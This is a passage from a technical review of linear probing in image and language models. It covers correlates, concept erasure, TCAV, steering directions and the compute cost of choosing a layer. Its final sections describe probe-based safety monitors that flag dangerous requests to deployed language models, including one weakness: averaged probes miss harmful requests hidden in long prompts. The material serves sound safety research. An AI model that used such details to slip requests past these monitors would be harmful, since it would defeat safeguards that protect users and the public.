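Shuffled labels can expose memorising, but a probe may also learn a real property of the images that happens to accompany the concept. *Probing the Probes* measured how far such properties can carry a probe. The experiment used a late block of an ImageNet ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

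1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on other images without a horse and collect 50 that it wrongly marks as positive.
3. Train a second probe with these 50 false positives in place of the horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with a horse and 100 without.

The second probe's training set contains no horses, so it has to rely on whatever caused the first probe's errors, perhaps fields or fences. Averaged over all 148 objects, probes trained this way scored 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing scores 50%, so the deliberately misaligned probes kept 24 of the ordinary probes' 31 points above chance. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room.

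The small training sets may have made the problem worse. With only 100 images and far more activations than images, every ordinary probe separated its training examples perfectly, and many different directions could have done so. Some of the false positives may also have contained the object without being labeled for it. Even so, an accuracy of 81% could not show whether a probe had learned "horse" or "the kind of place where horses stand". The study found that probes generally matched the intended concept better when they responded to it wherever it appeared in the image and their response lined up with its location.

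Different layers make different correlates of a concept easy to read, so a correlate can also determine which layer scores best in a sweep. Testing on data where the correlate no longer tracks the concept can detect this effect. The polar bear data in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* had this problem because two of the zoos held only females, so the background could reveal a bear's sex. Leaving out one bear at a time doesn't help, since other bears from the same zoo remain in training. The researchers also left out whole zoos, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 1.0, but that test included only two bears.

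Sometimes two concepts are so closely linked in the activations that one direction represents both. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such concept vectors entangled. They re-examined a published use of concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis and found that entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable, and that the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a vector meant. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts. If the vectors for "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" point in almost the same direction, an effect attributed to the belly may actually be due to the breast.

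### Where in the picture a probe responds

Another check is to cover part of the image and see how the probe's output changes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did this for their mapping networks on the synthetic train images. They moved a grey square across each image, ran every covered version through the frozen network, and recorded how the probe's output changed with the square's position.

In one picture, the output of a probe for passenger cars dropped when the square covered the only wagon with a circle inside. Another picture showed a train with two long wagons. The output of the probe for "has a long wagon" stayed the same when the square covered one of them and dropped only when the square partly covered both. This is correct, because a train needs only one long wagon to fit the concept.

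De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite made 1,200 such maps, 100 for each of 12 probes, and found that the concept explained the map in 94% of the images. This is good evidence that the probes respond to the right parts of the picture. However, they judged the maps by eye, knowing what they were looking for, and the 12 probes covered the concepts that had been easiest to read. On photographs, where a belly and a breast touch, a square may be too coarse to separate them.

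The animal study traced relevance back to individual pixels instead of covering them. For most gorillas, the sex probe depended on the face and anatomical regions. In pictures of females nursing an infant, it often depended on the infant as well. An infant is a useful clue that the adult is female, but it is a different concept, and the clue would be missing from pictures of females without young.

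Both methods follow the path from the image to the probe's answer. Neither involves the frozen network's own output, so a probe can pass these checks at a layer even if the network never uses that layer's information about the concept.

### Erasing a concept

If a network's output depends on a concept at some layer, removing the concept there should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For a yes-or-no concept, they would train a linear probe with a direction w of length 1 and remove that direction from every activation vector h:

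h′ = h − (w · h) w.

Since w · h′ = 0, this probe can no longer tell the examples apart. But another probe may still find the concept in a different direction, so the procedure trains a new probe on h′, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. One round is rarely enough, and removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs a concept, as *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle.

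The network then runs its remaining layers on the edited activations. Removing any directions can hurt accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the correct concept labels back to the edited network and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovers, the drop came from removing the concept and not something else along with it.

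The table shows the results at BERT's last layer, where the model's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing it | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
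| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read the start and end of phrases well, yet erasing that information did no harm. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, though six is a very small sample. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 directions, and BERT has only 768 activations per token, so removing that many directions of any kind leaves the model with very little.

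Elazar and colleagues then repeated the erasure layer by layer. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the coarse part of speech hurt prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes read it accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but erasure hurt prediction most at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. Comparing probe accuracy across layers would not have singled out layer 3 or layer 11.

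If erasing a concept at an early layer does little damage, the network may still use the concept, because later layers can rebuild it. With the words visible, erasing the part of speech in one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was erased further up. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may recover the concept from nonlinear traces. It may also remove correlated features, so Elazar and colleagues advise caution in drawing causal conclusions.

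In the bird classifier, overall accuracy might be too coarse to show the damage. If the network uses belly colour, erasing "yellow belly" should mainly confuse species that otherwise look alike. In BERT, the damage varied widely by part of speech. With the words hidden, erasing the part of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

### Sensitivity to a concept

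Gradients can be used to test whether a network uses a concept without removing anything from the network. Kim and colleagues' TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity ∇h(f_l(x)) · v is positive, where h computes the class score from layer l's activations and v is the concept vector. Only the sign of the sensitivity counts, so a concept that barely affects the class score for any image can have as high a TCAV score as one that strongly affects it for every image.

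The score also depends on the layer, and it can differ greatly between layers, as in the two-bit network from earlier. Suppose the class is "both bits on", which the network detects with h₂, and the concept is "exactly one bit on". The concept rules out the class, so raising the concept should lower the output.

At the hidden layer, the perfect linear probe uses h₁ − 2h₂, so v points along (1, −2). The output is h₂, so its gradient is (0, 1). The dot product of v and the gradient is negative, so the TCAV score is 0, which correctly counts the concept fully against the class. At the input, one of the best linear probes outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, so v points along (1, 1). The only input in the class has both bits on, and there the output rises with either bit, so the gradient is (1, 1). The dot product is now positive and the TCAV score is 1, which wrongly counts the concept fully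 in the class's favour. The error arises because the input probe has learned "at least one bit on", which agrees with the concept in three cases out of four.

Better probes would not remove all disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors, v₁ at an earlier layer and v₂ at a later one, consistent if adding either has the same effect further up. If g is the part of the network between the layers, and a₁ and a₂ are the two layers' activations for an input, this means

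g(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every input.

In the two-bit network, switching on the first bit moves the hidden layer by (1, 0) if the second bit is off and by (1, 1) if it is on, so no single v₂ can match both. Layers with nonlinear steps will generally behave like this, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that concept vectors cannot be consistent across layers. They recommend computing vectors at several layers, because a TCAV score measures sensitivity at one layer, not in the whole model.

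A gradient also describes the effect of a hypothetical change. The zebra score might rise if the activations moved in the "striped" direction, even if real zebra photographs hardly differ along it. Positive sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence that the network uses a concept than damage from erasing one that varies in real images.

### Editing activations

A larger edit shows how the network responds when the concept changes by a realistic amount. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested edits on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Changing the activations along a concept's vector raised the network's confidence in the correct class by about 20%, while changing a single unit had little effect. Comparison edits had almost no effect, so the size of the change doesn't explain the gain.

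Laguna and colleagues edit the activations of one image at a time. A user reads the concepts with a probe and sets some of them to new values. The method then replaces the layer's activations with ones that match those values. In one of their examples, an edit changes the network's prediction from grizzly bear, which was correct, to polar bear. In another, an edit corrects the prediction for an animal that the network had mistaken for an otter.

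A flipped answer shows that the later layers responded to the edited activations. It doesn't show that they responded to the concept alone, because an edit that changes the probe's output may also change correlated features. For example, if the probe for "white fur" also responds to snow, the edit may add features of snow to the activations.

In the gorilla experiments, the model finds the most similar individuals in a gallery of photographs, and the researchers excluded pictures of the same gorilla. When they added the sex direction to the activations at layer 9, the predicted match changed to a gorilla of the opposite sex for 24% of the photographs, compared with under 4% for random directions. As a further safeguard, they checked whether the edited images still landed in the region where ordinary images lie, and fewer than 1% fell outside it at the strength used.

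Probes read sex and age almost equally well, with peak AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.89, but steering age had a substantial effect only at strengths that pushed many images out of the normal region. Gorillas of the same age group form tighter clusters, so moving one into the other group takes stronger steering, and the weaker effect doesn't show that the model ignores age. Steering sex became effective only from the middle of the network. Choosing layer 9 for its balance between effect and damage therefore supports claims about use better than choosing it by probe accuracy. It still only identifies where an edit works, which may not be where the model first uses the concept.

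The researchers also probed the same network before its training on gorillas. The probes predicted sex about as well then as they did afterwards, so a high probe score for sex did not depend on training for the task.

### The best direction for reading is seldom the best for steering

The direction of the most accurate probe can be a poor choice for editing a concept, because it can include units that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose that unit 1 contains the concept plus some noise, and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only unit 1, so the average activations with and without it differ along (1, 0). Pushing the activations along the probe's direction therefore also changes unit 2, which has nothing to do with the concept.

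Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole range between these two choices in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their directions have the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for this variation, as a good probe does. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the plain difference of averages. The unit for λ is τ, the average variance per activation. When steering, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, because otherwise a direction could win just by causing more disruption.

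For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of averages. Probing and steering conflicted less for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages and a direction between them did 27 to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

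Moving to another layer does not resolve the conflict. In 59 of 60 combinations of ten depths, three models and two concepts, the direction that worked best for steering was at least as close to the difference of averages as the one that worked best for probing. If steering with a probe's direction has no effect at some layer, the layer may still matter and the direction may be the problem, so the difference of averages is worth trying before ruling the layer out. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula, and a trained logistic probe could behave somewhat differently.

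### What a probe reads and what a model reports

With language models, researchers can compare a probe's prediction with the model's own answer to the same question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 a list of nine sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them. They then asked the model to identify that sentence. A linear probe at layer 24 predicted which sentence it was from the activations at the position where the model gives its answer.

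| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would score 11.1%, so early in training the model's answers did not reflect the information, even though it was almost perfectly readable at the answer's position. Over the rest of training, the model's score rose by 78 points and the probe's by less than one, so the probe alone would not have revealed the change.

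The comparison is uneven because each probe learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model received no examples. The gap also depends on the layer at which the researchers altered the activations. The figures are for layer 0; when the alteration was at layer 6, the released model named the right sentence only 37.7% of the time. Rubin and colleagues point out that even when the probe and the model both succeed, the model may not base its answer on the features the probe found.

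Behaviour can also show that a program uses a concept without showing where. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied AlphaZero in the board game Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges. They probed every layer for nine patterns, such as the bridge, a pair of pieces that a player can join through either of two empty cells. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board by one fixed rule, which keeps all the information but destroys its meaning in the game. The patterns were easiest to read in the final layers when they could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when the position was less urgent.

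Lovering and colleagues then set up positions in which AlphaZero would lose unless it used the pattern. For example, if the opponent fills one of the bridge's cells, AlphaZero must fill the other. By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all the helpful patterns to win. But AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible moves, and the search passed these tests earlier in training than the network did. The researchers did not check whether failing to represent a bridge on a particular board led to a mistake on that board, and they say the causal link remains to be studied.

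### Concepts tied to the classifier's output

Some methods build the connection to the output into the probe's training. Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020), in *MACE*, attach a set of small networks between the last convolutional layer of a frozen image classifier and its first dense layer. For each class, these learn ten concepts, each consisting of a map of where it appears in the picture and a list of 32 numbers, e_j, that describes it regardless of location. The relevance of concept j to the class is

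r_j = θ_j · e_j,

where θ_j is a learned list of weights. Training makes σ(Σ r_j) match the probability that the frozen classifier gives to the class. A positive relevance therefore raises this probability and a negative one lowers it.

The concepts could match the classifier's probability through a different computation from the classifier's own, so MACE also reconstructs the first dense layer's output, z, from the concepts alone and feeds the reconstruction, z̃, back into the classifier. Training penalises both the distance between z and z̃ and any difference between the classifier's predictions for them. A low penalty shows that the concepts contain enough information for the rest of the classifier to produce the same prediction.

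Kumar and colleagues tested this on images by removing the regions that the concepts marked and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. It fell further than when they removed regions chosen at random or by about four other explanation methods. Removing a single concept, such as the ears, hardly changed the prediction, because the classifier could rely on the others. An erasure test on one concept can fail for the same reason.

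MACE finds its concepts without labels, so people have to name them by looking at the marked regions. For most images, one of the most relevant concepts was the background. The method is therefore good for discovering that a classifier relies on something nobody thought to label, but poorly suited to testing whether a bird classifier uses a specific concept such as yellow bellies. The concepts are sufficient for the classifier's answer at one attachment point, but the classifier itself may not divide the image this way.

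### Justifications from an ontology

In their train experiments, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also used the probes' predictions to justify each output of the frozen network. A justification is a set of rules and observed concepts that together logically imply the output, and no longer do if any one of them is removed.

For one picture, the type B network classified the train as type B. The probes detected a long train and a freight train, but not a passenger train. The first two results justify the classification because, under the rules, every long freight train is type B.

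For each network, the researchers generated justifications for 1,000 pictures of the type of train it detects. They counted a justification as correct if the probes were right about every concept in it.

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
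| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These rates are high, but they measure how often the justifications are true of the pictures. The probe accuracies show that the concepts are readable, and the occlusion maps suggest that the probes respond to the right wagons. The experiment doesn't test whether the networks' outputs depend on the concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that the justifications are "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs". They call them plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its result, and compare them to the reasons people find, when asked, for a choice they have already made.

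An erasure experiment could test the example above. If the type B network relies on "long train" at some layer, removing that concept there should make it reject long freight trains but still accept short trains with two passenger cars, which are type B whatever their length. If accuracy fell equally for both kinds of train, the edit would have damaged the network in general. If erasing the concept lowered accuracy for neither kind at any layer, the justification would still be true of the train but would probably not describe how the network recognised it.

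## What does the choice of layer cost in memory, computation and delay?

Storing a probe's inputs can take several hundred times as much space at one point in a network as at another, even if both probes add almost nothing to the computation needed to run the network. The total memory, computation and delay depend on how much of the frozen network has to run, how many activations the probe reads, and how many probes the experimenter trains before choosing one.

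### Activation sizes and storage

A ResNet50 normally takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design and listed the output size of each of its four stages. The table gives the storage calculated from those sizes at 32-bit precision (four bytes per number).

| Attachment point | Grid and channels | Activations per image | Storage for 1,000 images | Pooled numbers per image | Pooled storage for 1,000 images |
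|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 3.2 GB | 256 | 1 MB |
| End of stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 1.6 GB | 512 | 2 MB |
| End of stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 0.8 GB | 1,024 | 4 MB |
| End of stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 0.4 GB | 2,048 | 8 MB |

A linear probe on the full output of the first stage has 802,817 parameters, more than five times the number of values in the photograph. A mapping network with ten hidden units would have about 8 million parameters at that stage and 1 million at the last stage.

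Each stage halves the size of the full output but doubles the number of channels, so the early stages take the most storage without pooling and the least with it. The first stage's full output would take up 38 GB for all 11,788 photographs in the bird collection, while the last stage's pooled vectors would take up 97 MB. Storing the outputs of all 16 blocks for 1,000 images takes 22 GB in full and 60 MB pooled.

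Pooling loses the position of each response and dilutes small features. If a yellow belly fills one of the 49 cells in the last grid, that cell has only 1/49 of the weight in the average. The loss of position probably matters most in early layers, whose averages can show how much yellow a picture contains but not whether the yellow is on the bird's belly. Averaging separately over the four quarters of the picture would keep some of the layout, but would require storing 8,192 numbers per image in the last stage, or 33 MB for 1,000 images.

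### Running only part of the network

If you only need the probe's output, you can stop running the network at the layer where the probe is attached. A full pass through a ResNet50 takes about 3.8 billion multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The shares in the table are calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Network stops after | Share of computation | Share of weights to load |
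|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 20% | 1% |
| Stage 2 | 45% | 6% |
| Stage 3 | 81% | 33% |
| Stage 4 | almost 100% | 92% |

Computation is spread fairly evenly over the network because the number of channels doubles whenever the grid shrinks. Every block except the first in each stage takes about 218 million multiply-adds, so moving the probe one block earlier usually saves about 6% of a full pass. The weights are concentrated near the output, so stopping after the third stage saves two thirds of the memory for weights but only a fifth of the computation. The memory saving could matter on a small device such as a wildlife camera.

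An early probe's output can also determine whether the rest of the network runs. Suppose a probe after the second stage detects whether a photograph contains a bird, and the species classifier continues only if the probe detects one. The average computation is then 45% of a full pass plus 55% times the share of photographs that continue. If the probe detects a bird in one photograph in ten, the average is about 51% of a full pass. However, the classifier never runs in full on a photograph whose bird the probe misses.

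Attaching a probe to an early layer also shortens the delay, because layers run one after another. The delay may not fall by the same proportion as the computation, because moving the large early grids in and out of memory also takes time.

If the network has to produce an output anyway, attaching the probe early saves no computation in the network. The probe itself adds negligible computation. Even on the full output of the first stage, a linear probe needs about 0.8 million multiply-adds, or 0.02% of a full pass.

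### The cost of a layer sweep

Finding the layer can cost more than using it. If N is the number of labelled images, F the cost of running one image through the network, L the number of layers, C the number of concepts, R the number of probes trained for each layer and concept, and T the average cost of training one probe, a sweep costs about

N × F + L × C × R × T.

The first term doesn't grow with the number of layers or concepts, because all the probes can share the activations from a single pass.

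Training a linear probe on the last stage's pooled vectors, with 1,000 passes through 500 images, takes about 2 billion multiply-adds, less than running one photograph through the network. Training it the same way on the first stage's full output takes more computation than running 200 photographs through the network.

A thorough sweep for 11 bird concepts might cover 16 blocks, five folds and nine penalty strengths, which makes 7,920 probes. Training them all would take roughly as much computation as running 2,000 photographs through the network if the activations are pooled, and about 720,000 if they aren't. Chyung and colleagues, who pooled and compressed their activations, also found that the probes added little time. Getting predictions from roughly 200 concept probes and fitting a decision tree to them took only a few seconds, so the speed of the network was the main limit.

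When the full activations are needed, a simpler training method can save a lot of time. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) compared support vector machines with a vector that points from the average of all the examples to the average of the positive ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this vector has the same direction as the difference between the positive and negative averages. The comparison used 60 concept images and 60 random images per probe, and the results were averaged over many concepts and several layers of each network.

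| Network | Average activations per layer | Time, support vector machine | Time, averages | Accuracy, support vector machine | Accuracy, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 206,169 | 45 s | 0.4 s | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet50 | 341,197 | 135 s | 1.1 s | 87% | 89% |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 140,560 | 51 s | 1.1 s | 81% | 82% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 753,830 | 270 s | 5.5 s | 93% | 90% |

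The method that needed less computation was slightly more accurate in every network where both methods finished, except ConvNeXt-XXL. For a still larger network, with 1.9 million activations per layer, the support vector machines had not finished after four days.

These results seem to conflict with the animal study, where the difference of averages did clearly worse than optimised probes. The small training sets may explain part of this. An optimised probe can correct for how activations vary together, but 120 images are far too few to estimate these relationships reliably across hundreds of thousands of activations. With pooled vectors and more labels, optimising the boundary takes little time and may be worth it.

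The difference in speed matters most when a study trains probes many times. Schmalwasser and colleagues followed texture concepts while a ResNet50 was being trained. After each pass through the training data, they used four layers and 100 sets of random images, which required 400 probes per concept. At the average speeds above, training those 400 probes would take about 15 hours with support vector machines and seven minutes with averages.

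### Storing activations or computing them again

Papers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic give opposite advice on whether to store activations for training probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving them to disk, because this made it much faster for the Google DeepMind team to try new kinds of probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the model again during training, because the Anthropic team found that moving saved activations in and out of storage took far longer than recomputing them. The Anthropic team also trained several probes at once on each fresh set of activations, so that the probes shared a single forward pass.

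Kramár and colleagues point out that the difference comes from where the probes attach. Their probes read one layer, while Anthropic's read all of them. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, the activations for a 1,000-token text take up 16 MB at one layer and 524 MB across all layers. For 10,000 such texts, the totals are 164 GB and 5.2 TB. Averaging each text's activations over its tokens before storing them would reduce the single-layer total to 164 MB, but the experimenter could then no longer try other ways of combining the tokens.

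### Compressing the probe's input

*What are They Thinking?* (May 2026) tested how small probes can be, as a step towards monitoring a language model for many concepts at once. It covered four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) in seven models. It used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most, and gave the probe only the activations' coordinates along the first few. The directions came from the unlabelled sentence templates behind the training examples, so the same set can serve every concept.

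The table shows the accuracy of ambition probes that read the last token. The final column shows uncompressed probes, which have 4,096 parameters for the Llama model, 2,304 for Gemma and 896 for Qwen.

| Model and layer | 20 parameters | 40 | 80 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 15 of 32 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B, last layer | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 15 of 26 | 77% | 80% | 83% | 91% |
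| Gemma 2 2B, last layer | 74% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, layer 15 of 24 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, last layer | 75% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

Compression changes which layer is best. At full size, the middle and last layers were within one percentage point of each other in all three models. When the probes were compressed to 80 parameters, the last layer was better by 3 to 8 points. In the middle layers, the concept may lie more along directions in which ordinary text varies little, and this kind of compression discards those directions. Someone who plans to compress a probe should therefore run the layer sweep with compressed probes.

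Compression sometimes improved accuracy at the first layer. In the Qwen model, first-layer accuracy rose from 69% with all 896 parameters to 74% with 80, perhaps because the smaller probe overfitted less.

For a single concept, compression increases the computation. Calculating 80 coordinates from 4,096 activations takes 327,680 multiplications, while an uncompressed linear probe needs only 4,096. Probes for different concepts can share the coordinates, so compression reduces the total computation once there are at least 82 concepts. Even 1,000 uncompressed probes would need just 4.1 million multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of what an 8-billion-parameter model already does. Compression is more useful for storage, because 80 numbers per token take up about a fiftieth of the space of 4,096.

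The research experiments took about 1,080 GPU hours in total, much more computation than using any of the probes requires.

### Probes in deployed language models

Developers of language models use probes to detect requests for help with dangerous tasks. The usual alternative is a separate language model that processes the same text, which can make the service substantially more expensive. A probe reuses activations the main model has already computed.

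Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), using a model from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained linear probes on intermediate activations with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, far more than the few hundred labels that were enough for concepts in image classifiers. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. Their resource estimates are illustrative because the model's true size is confidential.

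| Method | Added cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | below a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, running average | 0.1% | at least as good as a separate model costing 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | similar to a separate model costing 25% |

The two probes required the same resources but combined the tokens differently. One takes a plain average over the prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt has little effect on the result. The other scores every token, updates a running average that gives half its weight to the newest score, and uses the highest value the average reaches. Early experiments found that probe quality stayed high up to the last layer, so the pooling method probably mattered more here than the exact depth.

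Anthropic's 2026 system uses a linear probe on the joined activations of all layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that probes on fewer layers were consistently less accurate. Once trained, the all-layer probe still needs little computation. In their example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model with 4 billion parameters. On a fixed set of test conversations, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

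The full system combines the two. The probe checks everything, and the separate classifier checks only what the probe flags. If the classifier costs c per conversation and the probe sends it a share f of them, the average cost is

probe cost + f × c.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of conversations, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic reports that it adds about 1% to the model's computation in total, compared with 23.7% for the earlier separate classifiers.

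The probe uses very little computation, so the system's total depends almost entirely on f, the share of requests passed on. Attaching the probe to a layer where it is more accurate can therefore reduce the total. If a better layer lowered f from 5.5% to 4% and the system missed no more dangerous requests than before, computation would fall by about a quarter.

Kramár and colleagues attached their probes to a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The probe they selected passes each token's activations through a small nonlinear network, takes weighted averages of the outputs over ten-token windows, and keeps the highest average. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Flash to classify the prompt. Its weighted error, which counts false alarms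 on ordinary requests most heavily, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. When Flash classified the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

A linear probe that averaged over all tokens at the same layer had an error of 6.18%. When both probes were trained only on shorter prompts, it missed 99% of the harmful requests hidden in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%. Another probe, trained on both short and long prompts, had an error of 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Improving how the probe combined tokens achieved most of the same gain without the extra cost.

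Probes can also reduce delay. A separate classifier that checks a model's output has to run at least one pass of its own after each new piece of text, whereas a probe can give its score while the main model is still generating. The advantage is smaller for prompts, because a small separate classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the main model. Sending a conversation to a second classifier adds delay only for the few conversations that the first one flags.

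### When the cheaper layer is also the more accurate one

Chyung and colleagues found that probes for general concepts in a ResNet50 were most accurate on average at the third stage. That stage also requires less computation than the fourth if the network's own output isn't needed, and its pooled vectors are half the size. Odonnat and colleagues found that a probe at 60% depth in a language model gave better average results than one at the last layer. A program that only sorts documents by topic could skip the remaining 40% of the blocks.

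The concept "yellow belly" probably becomes readable only in the last two stages, so stopping after the second would save more than half the computation but could make the probe useless. Stopping after the third instead of the fourth would save only 19%, which a small loss of accuracy could easily outweigh. If the bird classifier is identifying the species anyway, all four stages have to run, so stopping early saves nothing and the choice should be based on accuracy.

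When a network has probes for several concepts, the deepest probe determines how much of the network must run. If ten concepts can be probed accurately after the second stage but an eleventh needs the fourth, adding the eleventh more than doubles the computation. It may be better to accept a less accurate probe for that concept, or to run the upper stages only for images where that probe's output matters.
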